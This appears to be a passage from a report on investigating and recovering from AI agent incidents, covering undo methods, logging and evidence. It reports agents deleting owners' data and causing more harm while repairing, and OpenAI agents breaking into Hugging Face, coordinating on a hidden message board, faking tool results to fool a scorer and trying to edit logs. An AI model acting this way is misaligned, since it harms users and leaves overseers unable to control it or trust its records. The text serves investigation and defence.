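*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or program restoring that state must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS recovery brought back the missing data, but it was not an exact restoration by this standard, because PocketOS needed Railway's help and the rental firms had already been affected by the loss.

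Restoring even a perfect copy can destroy work that people have done since it was made. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a snapshot of a file recovered the text from before the agent's edit but erased what a second writer had added afterwards. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but the procedure did not merge changes that overlapped. In a database experiment, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone else had added to the table. PocketOS faced a similar risk, because restoring Friday's database unchanged would have erased any bookings that Crane and his customers had re-entered on Saturday.

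It helps to sort actions by what recovery can achieve:

- A reversible action is one whose earlier state someone can restore exactly, such as an edit to a private file with a saved copy.
- A compensable action cannot be erased, but a later action can offset its effect, as a refund offsets a charge.
- An irreversible action allows neither, as when an agent publishes a secret or deletes the only copy of a file.

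Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a disk is reversible only if a complete, current copy exists, so a single label for each tool will often be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes. Of the 203 tools that did more than read data, they put 115 in the most severe class. These were draft labels. Sufi then reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. People drawing up such lists may therefore overestimate what they can undo, though a single reviewer is weak evidence.

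### The saga method

The standard method for compensation comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, which becomes a problem if the transaction lasts hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn, and giving each a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. They called the series a saga.

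The system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps finish, in the order T1, T2, …, Tn, or the saga stops after some step j and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

A compensating transaction undoes the intended effect of a step but does not necessarily restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It must not write back the number from before the booking, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled since.

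Suppose an agent at a small company confuses two customers with similar names. It changes one customer's email address, charges that customer's card and emails a receipt to the new address. It then replaces the key the company's software uses to reach its payment service and deletes a disk it takes to be unused. Someone notices and aborts the run after the fifth step.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
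|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the customer's record | Put back the old email address, unless someone has changed it since | Messages that went to the wrong address |
| 2. Charge the card | Refund the charge | Days without the money, perhaps a bank fee |
| 3. Email the receipt | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first email |
| 4. Replace the payment key | Issue another key and install it wherever the software needs it | Payments that failed in the meantime |
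| 5. Delete the disk | Restore it from a copy, if one exists | Anything written after the copy, or the whole disk |

The company should work from the bottom of the table to the top. The refund needs a working payment key, so the key has to come first. The correction has to reach whoever received the receipt, so it should go out before anyone changes the email address back.

Undoing the steps in reverse order means restoring the disk first, which fails if no copy exists. Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that a failed compensating action could leave a system stuck, unable to finish the saga or abort it. They suggested providing a second version of the compensating code, or asking a programmer to step in, which they called "not an elegant solution" but a practical one. A sensible person would refund the customer straight away and look for the disk meanwhile, but the basic method has no rule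 for skipping a step.

The email is harder to classify. Garcia-Molina and Salem hold that a second letter explaining the problem can compensate for the first. Waghmare and Sufi put delivering content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message. A correction is probably enough for a mistaken receipt, but if the email had contained another customer's bank details, the recipient would still know them after a second email.

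The method is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. A saga system starts compensating when a step fails or someone aborts the saga, but in an agent incident the harmful step has often succeeded. For example, Railway's server carried out the PocketOS deletion, so there was no failure to trigger compensation. Compensation then has to wait until a person notices, and by that time other people may have acted on the new state.

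Sagas also need someone to define each compensating action, but Garcia-Molina and Salem allow a programmer to do this just before the step becomes final, without knowing the whole sequence. A harness could do the same by storing a matching undo command with every tool call, provided the agent uses only tools that come with one. This doesn't work if the agent has a general command line, or if it finds a token and writes its own request to another company's server, as happened at PocketOS.

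### Research on undo for agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build undo into a harness. It argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check an agent's code beforehand, so a harness could let the agent act and then let the user reverse the result. For example, the harness could save a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. For actions that can't be undone, the paper proposes limiting the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it.

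Later systems borrowed from sagas. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them: SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on prompts to find the compensation for each operation, because a model can get this wrong. The objection is serious because a wrong compensation is another unwanted action, taken when the system is already in a bad state.

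Another approach is to delay outside effects. *Cordon* (2026) holds them back until the harness has checked the whole task, then releases or discards them together. *Atomix* (2026) lets tools run when the agent calls them but makes their effects permanent only when it is safe. The receipt in the example above would still be held back when someone noticed the mistake. Delay works less well when the agent needs the real result of one step before taking the next, and it doesn't protect against requests that bypass the harness.

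In tests, agents have recovered poorly from faults on their own. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran business tasks in pairs, once normally and once with a fault. In its main experiment, a service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived, so the agent could not tell whether the action had happened. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. With a harness that repeated failed calls, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

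The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and not carry it out again. It worked every time on the three tasks whose services supported it, but most services didn't support it, so the duplicate rate across all tasks fell only to 45.4%. The main experiment used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

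*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail and payment apps that agents operate by writing short programs. When a program fails halfway, its earlier actions have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and tries again. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent did something harmful as it continued. Adjusted for the sampling method, the rate was 24.6%, with an uncertainty range of about 16% to 34%.

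Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an action. Four deleted existing data, for example by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the 30 agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run. At most six of the 143 cases involved a model from 2026, so current agents may well do better.

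A monitor that looked for repeated calls would have caught 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. In a small trial, asking the model to supply its own idempotency keys did not help, because it gave the same operation a new key when it tried again. An investigator who finds an agent's first error should keep reading, since the worst damage may have come from the attempted repair. A software engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly says that when agents run a company's systems, one wrong decision can prompt further actions that make things worse.

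It is usually safer for a person to direct the repair, or at least to approve each step, because an agent can do more damage while trying to undo an error. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, this happened in August 2026, when the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Agents can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. In 2025, Replit's coding agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that there are often several ways back to a safe state, and that people care which one an agent takes. For example, the fastest repair may lose a day of the user's work that a slower one would save.

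### Three recoveries

In three well-known cases in 2026, agents deleted important data, and the owners recovered it from copies that the agents' commands had not deleted. The copies survived for different reasons.

Railway recovered PocketOS's recent data from copies at another site, which the agent's deletion request had not affected. PocketOS could not see those copies, so it depended on Railway to find and restore the data. According to the OECD's machine-written entry, the outage lasted 30 hours.

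Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code had run a command that destroyed the site's cloud infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The automated snapshots disappeared with the database. Grigorev paid for a more expensive support plan to get help quickly, and Amazon's cloud support staff found a copy that he could not see in his own account. They restored it after about a day.

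Having a backup is not enough if deleting the original also deletes the backup. The snapshots were deleted along with the database they were supposed to protect, so the agent did not have to look for them or decide to delete them. In both cases, neither the agent nor the customer could reach the copy that survived. That protected the copy, but it also left the customer dependent on a provider that might have kept no such copy or might have taken a week to find it.

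In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that they survived only because Claude could not reach Dropbox's version history.

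That explanation is plausible, but Dropbox offers only limited protection. It copies changes between a user's computer and its servers, so deleting a file on the computer normally deletes the current online copy too. The user can still restore earlier versions through the Dropbox account, but an agent that could also use a browser logged in to that account might have reached those versions as well. Services also tend to keep old versions for a limited time, so a professor who noticed the loss only the following autumn might have found nothing to restore.

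Baude's recovery comes closest to exact restoration, because users can normally restore earlier versions from Dropbox without asking its staff. Three cases that ended well are weak evidence of how often data survives, and none of these owners seems to have planned for an agent that deletes things. A deployer can check in advance whether data would survive by listing everything that every credential on the agent's machine can delete, including anything deleted automatically as a result. At least one recent copy should not be on that list, and the deployer should know how to restore it.

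## What the records must contain

The request that deleted PocketOS's database showed which volume it targeted and which token authorised it. But a script or a person could have sent the same request, so the request alone was not enough to tell what sent it or why.

A log is therefore sufficient for a question if the possible answers would have left different entries in it. An investigator can test this by listing the rival explanations and working out which entries each would have left. If two explanations would have left the same entries, the investigator cannot use the log to choose between them, however long it is. The test assumes that the log is complete and genuine, which investigators have to check separately.

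### Four questions and the records they need

To establish what an agent did, an investigator needs the full arguments and result of each tool call. The tool's name is rarely enough, because an agent with a command line can do almost anything through it. The result is not conclusive, since confirmations can go missing, so the investigator also needs records of the affected system's state before and after the call.

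Explaining why the agent took the harmful action requires a much fuller record. The investigator needs everything the model read before it requested the action: the harness's built-in instructions, the deployer's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions, notes from earlier runs, and any files or web pages the agent opened. A harness may shorten or summarise a long conversation to fit the model's limits, so the full history of a run can differ from the text the model received at a given step. The most useful record is therefore the exact input to the model call that requested the harmful action. The model's chain of thought is also relevant, though it may not reflect what produced the action.

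Investigators trying to establish whether anyone authorised the action need details that many logs leave out, including which account or key the agent used, who issued it, for what purpose, and what it actually allowed. At PocketOS, a log of the token's permissions alone would have made the deletion look authorised, although Crane had created the token only to manage web domains. If a person approved an action, the record should include what the approval screen displayed, because someone who clicked "allow" beside a shortened command may not have agreed to all of it.

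To help investigators determine whether the agent would repeat the harmful action, the records must contain the exact versions of the model and the harness, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the software picks among likely words), and the state of the systems when the run began. A product name is too vague, since vendors update their harnesses often and the same model name may later refer to a newer version. These records let investigators run the agent again under similar conditions, but a log of one run cannot show how often the behaviour occurs.

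### What incident reports should include

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases rarely help in finding causes, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. They propose a three-part list of what investigators need. For each part, they separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep and give investigators on request.

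The first part is activity logs, which record the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as a filter or a second model that checks the first. Reports could include redacted logs or only the portions that aren't sensitive, but companies should keep the complete logs, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and a label for each component.

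The second is system documentation and access. A report should give the exact model and system version, a link to any public documentation, and settings such as the random seed, the number that initializes the software's random choices. Companies should also keep change logs for the model and the harness. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator with only the finished model would have struggled to form that hypothesis. For severe incidents, investigators might also need the harness code or direct access to the model, perhaps on the company's premises.

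The third part is tool information. Reports should name each tool and its version, and explain what it lets the agent do and what credentials it requires. Companies should keep a record of what the agent tried to do with the tool, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They should also record whether the agent gained access with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. Some of this never appears in a transcript. For example, screenshots from one browser session won't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

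Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information, including the advisories, whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Labelling outside text more clearly might solve the first problem but do little for the second.

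The list is a good starting point, but it has no separate entry for human approvals, which are needed to establish who authorised an action. It also includes a description of "what the agent was likely trying to achieve", which developers would keep with the agent's requests to other services. That description is an interpretation, and the company writing it may favour an innocent explanation, so it should be stored apart from the record of what the agent did.

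### What tracing tools record

Many companies already collect data about how their software runs, often in formats defined by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Linked spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies the fields for agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tools. The spring 2026 versions compare with the list from Ezell and colleagues as follows.

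| Record | Ezell and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | Keep in full; report a redacted version | Off by default |
| Tool names | Report | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and results | Keep; report if not sensitive | Off by default |
| Model and agent version | Report | Required if available |
| Sampling settings | Report if not sensitive | Recommended |
| Identity and permissions | Report what access the tool requires; keep how the agent got it | No field |
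| Human approvals | No separate entry | No field |
| State of the systems acted on | Keep | No field |

OpenTelemetry leaves out the content by default because it is often sensitive and bulky. It also cites storage costs, regulation, and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. Developers can choose to record the content directly in the trace, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

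Engineers usually collect traces to find slow, failing or expensive operations, and the default suits that purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from May 2026, opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. Model names, durations and amounts of text may be enough to find the delay. They would have been much less useful to PocketOS, because a default trace of its agent's run would probably have shown a successful call to a command-line tool but not the word "volumeDelete".

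According to the same guide, several coding agents can export data in this format, including Visual Studio Code's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, though what they export varies. In Copilot, one setting turns on the export and another adds the full content. A deployer has to turn on the second setting before an incident, because turning it on afterwards doesn't recover the content of the agent's earlier activity.

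The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Two companies' traces may therefore use different field names, and investigators who combine them need to know which version each company used. The conventions still treat content as optional, and Wang notes that the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

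### Legal duties to keep logs

The most relevant general rules on logging are in *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which doesn't apply yet. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant modifications, and monitor how the system operates. Article 12 prescribes specific entries, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, it doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or chains of thought, so companies and regulators could disagree about whether a log without them is adequate.

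Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change either period. Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it does not require the deployer of an agent to obtain the model developer's logs.

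All three articles are among the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Even after the start dates, the deployer of an ordinary coding or customer service agent may have no duty under these articles to keep logs.

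The same regulation lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to retain data and documents. This power mainly covers products whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it could apply to Claude Code but probably not to another company's agent built on Claude. The power is meant for checking compliance with the AI Act. A business that has lost its data cannot use such an order to preserve evidence for a claim, and an order cannot recover logs that have already been deleted.

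### Who holds the records

Usually no single party has all the records. The deployer usually has the task, its own written rules, the files the agent changed and the logs of tools that run on its machines. It should also know which credentials it issued but, like Crane, may not know what they allow. The agent vendor knows the harness version and the built-in instructions, and may keep copies of the conversation and any approvals.

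The model developer has records of how it served each request, including the exact model version, the settings and any safety filter that intervened. It may also be the only party with the raw chain of thought, since some developers show customers only a summary or nothing. If the deployer reaches the model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, that company may have some of these records instead. The infrastructure provider has records of the requests that reached its systems, but even extensive records may not show where the requests originated. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell which model was behind an intrusion into its systems.

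The model developer may delete its share of the records under a privacy setting. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements with Anthropic. The company then keeps no copy of what they send or what the model returns, unless the law requires one or it needs one to fight misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated checks for harmful use. Those results might show that a check had flagged a conversation, but they would not contain the instructions or the tool calls. An honest mistake by the agent, such as deleting the wrong folder, might not trigger a check.

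From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days, even for organisations that had zero retention agreements. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company was backing away from the requirement, which businesses said made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. A deployer that chooses zero retention should assume that its own copy of a transcript may be the only one. If the developer never showed the deployer the raw chain of thought, there may be no copy of it anywhere.

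### The case against recording everything

Keeping a full transcript can be dangerous. It may contain medical details or private messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. An agent that opens a file of passwords copies them into its transcript, so anyone who breaks into the log store gets the passwords. In the PocketOS case, a complete log would probably have included a working token with power over the whole Railway account.

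A harness can redact a password by replacing it with a label that identifies it, so investigators can see which credential the agent used without being able to use it themselves. Personal details are harder to remove automatically, and removing them can destroy evidence. If an agent confused two customers with similar names, redacting both names in the log would hide the likely reason. It is safer to keep the original under strict access controls and circulate a redacted copy.

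Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, a simple logger saves the same text repeatedly. If each step adds 1,000 words, saving the full input at each of 100 steps takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million words. Saving each piece once takes 100,000 words, and investigators can rebuild every input from a short list of which pieces went into each call. Screenshots take far more space, and a company with millions of runs may still have to choose which to keep.

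Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Built-in instructions and harness code are part of what an agent vendor sells, and a competitor could use raw chains of thought to train its own model. Giving investigators confidential access addresses much of this concern, but fewer people can then check their conclusions. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends. They also note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents, and a court may order a company to disclose whatever it has kept. But a company that deletes everything also loses the evidence that it acted properly.

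The most practical compromise is to keep complete logs for a short time and suspend deletion once someone reports an incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend this, and Anthropic adopted a version of it in its June rules, which provided for automatic deletion after the retention period unless the data was under a safety investigation or the law required keeping it. On the first day, a deployer should send every other party the relevant times and conversation identifiers and ask them to suspend deletion, because a hold at one company does not stop automatic deletion at another.

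This works only if someone notices the harm in time. Crane knew about his lost database the same day, so 30 days would have been enough. But Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident until August, and would have found nothing if it had deleted those test runs after a month. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend money. Logs for such agents should be kept at least until after the next check of the accounts.

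### A wrong refund at three levels of detail

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. A customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp, and the agent refunds the whole order. In the invented log below, each column adds detail to the one on its left.

| Time | Default trace | With tool arguments and results | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Model call, 3 seconds | Nothing more | Rules: refund damaged items; get approval above £100. Email: "The lamp arrived broken. Please refund it." |
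| 09:14:05 | "Look up order" succeeded | Order 7731: desk £432, lamp £48, total £480 | No earlier refunds on this order |
| 09:14:06 | Model call, 4 seconds | Nothing more | Chain of thought: "The order arrived damaged. The total is £480, so this needs approval." |
| 09:16:32 | No entry | No entry | Supervisor approves "refund for broken lamp, order 7731"; the screen shows no amount |
| 09:16:33 | "Issue refund" succeeded | Order 7731, £480, accepted | The agent's account can refund up to £500 |

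An investigator could conclude from the default trace that the agent issued a refund at 09:16:33, and could probably match it to a £480 payment in the shop's bank records. A correct refund would have left the same entries, so the trace does not show that anything went wrong. It also has a gap of more than two minutes before the refund, which a slow server or a person taking time to decide could have caused.

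The tool arguments and results show that the £480 matches the order total the first tool returned, and that the payment tool received a request for that amount, so the harness did not alter the figure or send the payment twice. But the log still does not show whether the refund was a mistake, a proper refund or the result of an attack. The customer might have returned the desk as well, which would make the refund correct, or the email might have contained hidden instructions to refund everything.

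With the full record, the investigator can establish that the customer asked only for the price of the lamp and that the shop overpaid by £432. The email contained no hidden instructions. The agent followed the rule about approval, but the supervisor approved a lamp refund on a screen that didn't show the amount, and the payment was within the account's £500 limit. The shop can fix the screen straight away. The chain of thought suggests that the model treated one broken item as damage to the whole order, but the investigator still needs to test this. If the shop has also kept the model version, harness version and sampling settings, it can run the same email through the agent again, perhaps a hundred times, to find out whether the mistake was rare or something the agent does with most partial refunds.

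## Whether the records are complete, genuine and readable

The furniture shop can use its log to explain the refund only if no entries are missing and nobody has falsified the rest. The shop could check that in an afternoon by comparing a few lines with its bank statement and asking the supervisor. OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face intrusion were much harder to check, because they included more than a thousand transcripts, often many millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and some of the agents had tried to falsify them.

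The most detailed public examination of such records is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, on terms agreed with the company. They focused on 7 to 13 July, the week of the break-in.

### Completeness, integrity and provenance

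Records are complete if they include every relevant event in the systems and period under investigation. They have integrity if they have not changed since they were created. Their provenance is which person, program or model produced each one and who has held it since.

A log can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the shop's harness never recorded approvals, the log would be incomplete even if nobody had altered it. If someone later changed the lamp's price in the log, the log would lose its integrity. If a thief had written from the customer's account, the log might contain the full, unaltered email but identify the wrong sender.

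### Gaps in OpenAI's data

OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of data. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to post, and the investigators' software pieced them together into roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The other set contained about 1,300 transcripts with their chains of thought.

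The transcripts arrived in batches, and the early batches were a poor sample of the whole. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws that agents exploited. METR tested this selection by taking messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. It traced three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and a more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the selection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

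For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. METR learned only after receiving them that agents had falsified some tool records. A search for known signs of an attack tends to return runs investigators already understand, so it is a bad way to find out what else happened.

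To estimate how complete the final set was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the agent that wrote the message but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a stretch of activity. It found no author for the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of what appeared on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity there.

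If 93 of 100 sampled messages match, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 86% to 97%. METR also had a second estimate that did not depend on tracing messages. The agents worked in isolated environments called containers, which sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased recent parts of the transcript and of the agent's memory but left its messages on the board. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity from the transcripts, which is consistent with the sample. One agent remarked in its chain of thought on messages it had written but did not remember sending.

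The test starts from messages on one board, so it cannot count agents that never posted there. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. METR found this estimate consistent with what it saw but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. The "over 90%" figure therefore covers only one board in one week, and the share of everything the agents did could be lower.

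### Rebuilding the times of actions

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 40 steps later at 10:20, METR would date the tenth step to 10:05.

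METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and a time is easy to estimate when the next clock reading is close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off.

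OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions to compare with METR's estimates. The estimates were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between clock readings. The sample is small, but it is a better test in one respect, because the correct times came from OpenAI's systems instead of from the transcripts.

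Times this accurate can show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face around midday on 11 July, but not which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart. METR's own analysis found an apparently falsified tool record dated before the message board existed. METR suspects that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the record wasn't falsified.

### Falsified tool records

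Agents falsified tool records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments like this one and easy to spot. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for how they had solved their tasks, but OpenAI wasn't using one.

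These records would pass a strict integrity test, because as far as METR could tell, nobody changed the transcripts after OpenAI's system stored them. But the transcripts recorded false provenance from the start, since a result that appeared to come from a tool came from the agent. This undermines an investigator's most basic use of a transcript, which is to establish what the agent did.

The true number is probably higher than 96, because the AI that searched for falsified records missed some, including those of the agent that founded the message board, and a careful falsification would be harder to find than a test. METR thinks it unlikely that agents managed anything much more ambitious, because it would expect to see intermediate attempts and saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it works best for techniques that agents developed together on the board, and METR did not search the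 board thoroughly for signs of success.

The board's integrity is also uncertain. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, and METR found no case where they succeeded. However, OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. METR had no transcripts from those last days, so it could not check whether agents had used those rights to change old messages.

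METR relied largely on OpenAI's account of the data's provenance. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to contradict this, but METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. The agents also signed messages with names they had made up. METR at first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of some project, but learned on its third visit that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. Tracing a message to the transcript of the run that produced it is a much safer way to identify the author than relying on the signature.

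### Protecting a log

The most useful protection is to record an agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot reach. Agents in the July incident often edited log files on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. A deployer can do something similar by immediately sending each entry to a service that accepts new entries but blocks changes to existing ones, using a password that the agent never sees. The service still cannot tell whether a tool result was falsified before it arrived.

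Logs kept by other parties can expose a false entry. Suppose the transcript of PocketOS's agent had shown a harmless file listing at the second Railway's servers recorded a "volumeDelete" request. Crane would have known something was wrong with the transcript, because the agent had no access to Railway's logs. In the July incident, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents losing access at that time. Hugging Face later released a technical timeline, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed", and METR relied on it for some of the facts about the attack. The comparison works only for actions that reached someone else's systems, and the two parties' clocks must agree or differ by a known amount.

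A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short string called a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data with a chosen fingerprint. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the fingerprint of the entry before it. The table shows three entries from the furniture shop, with invented four-character fingerprints instead of the usual 64-character ones.

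| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05 Order 7731: desk £432, lamp £48 | None | a41f |
| 2 | 09:16:32 Supervisor approves refund for broken lamp | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | 09:16:33 Refund of £480 accepted | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose the supervisor later changes the second entry to "approves refund for whole order". Its fingerprint changes from 7c02 to, say, 19d8. The third fingerprint was calculated from 7c02, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the third fingerprint no longer matches. The supervisor could hide the mismatch by replacing the third fingerprint too, but the new one would differ from e95b.

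This helps only if someone outside the shop has kept a copy of e95b. Otherwise the supervisor can rebuild the whole chain undetected. The supervisor could also delete the third entry, since the first two form a valid chain on their own. A company that uses hash chains should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone who can't alter the log, such as a customer or an auditor.

A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the computer wrote it. If an agent had made the payment tool appear to refund £48 when £480 left the shop's account, the chain would preserve the wrong figure, and an investigator would need the bank statement to find the missing £432. The falsified tool records in OpenAI's transcripts would also have passed a hash check. A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

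### Proving which model produced an output

A deployer usually has to take the vendor's word for which model an agent is using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the replies, and that reading the replies is not a reliable way to tell. There is no sign of a substitution at PocketOS, but if one had happened, anyone testing Claude Opus 4.6 to explain the deletion would have been testing the wrong model.

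Anthropic and its academic partners have built a prototype, FlashProve, for proving which model weights produced a reply. The model's provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint. It then attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The prototype works on a large model but needs a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters, in which producing the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. One high-end chip could handle about 110 tokens a second, and each request of 1,024 tokens needed a proof of about 19 megabytes. At those rates, a run of five million tokens would take almost 13 hours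 and produce about 90 gigabytes of proofs, before counting the extra work that long conversations involve. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, so the process is already much faster. An investigation might also need a proof only for the single model call that requested the harmful action.

The software also needs checking. Anthropic's team wrote a machine-checked proof that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not guarantee that its paper, the proven protocol and the running code match.

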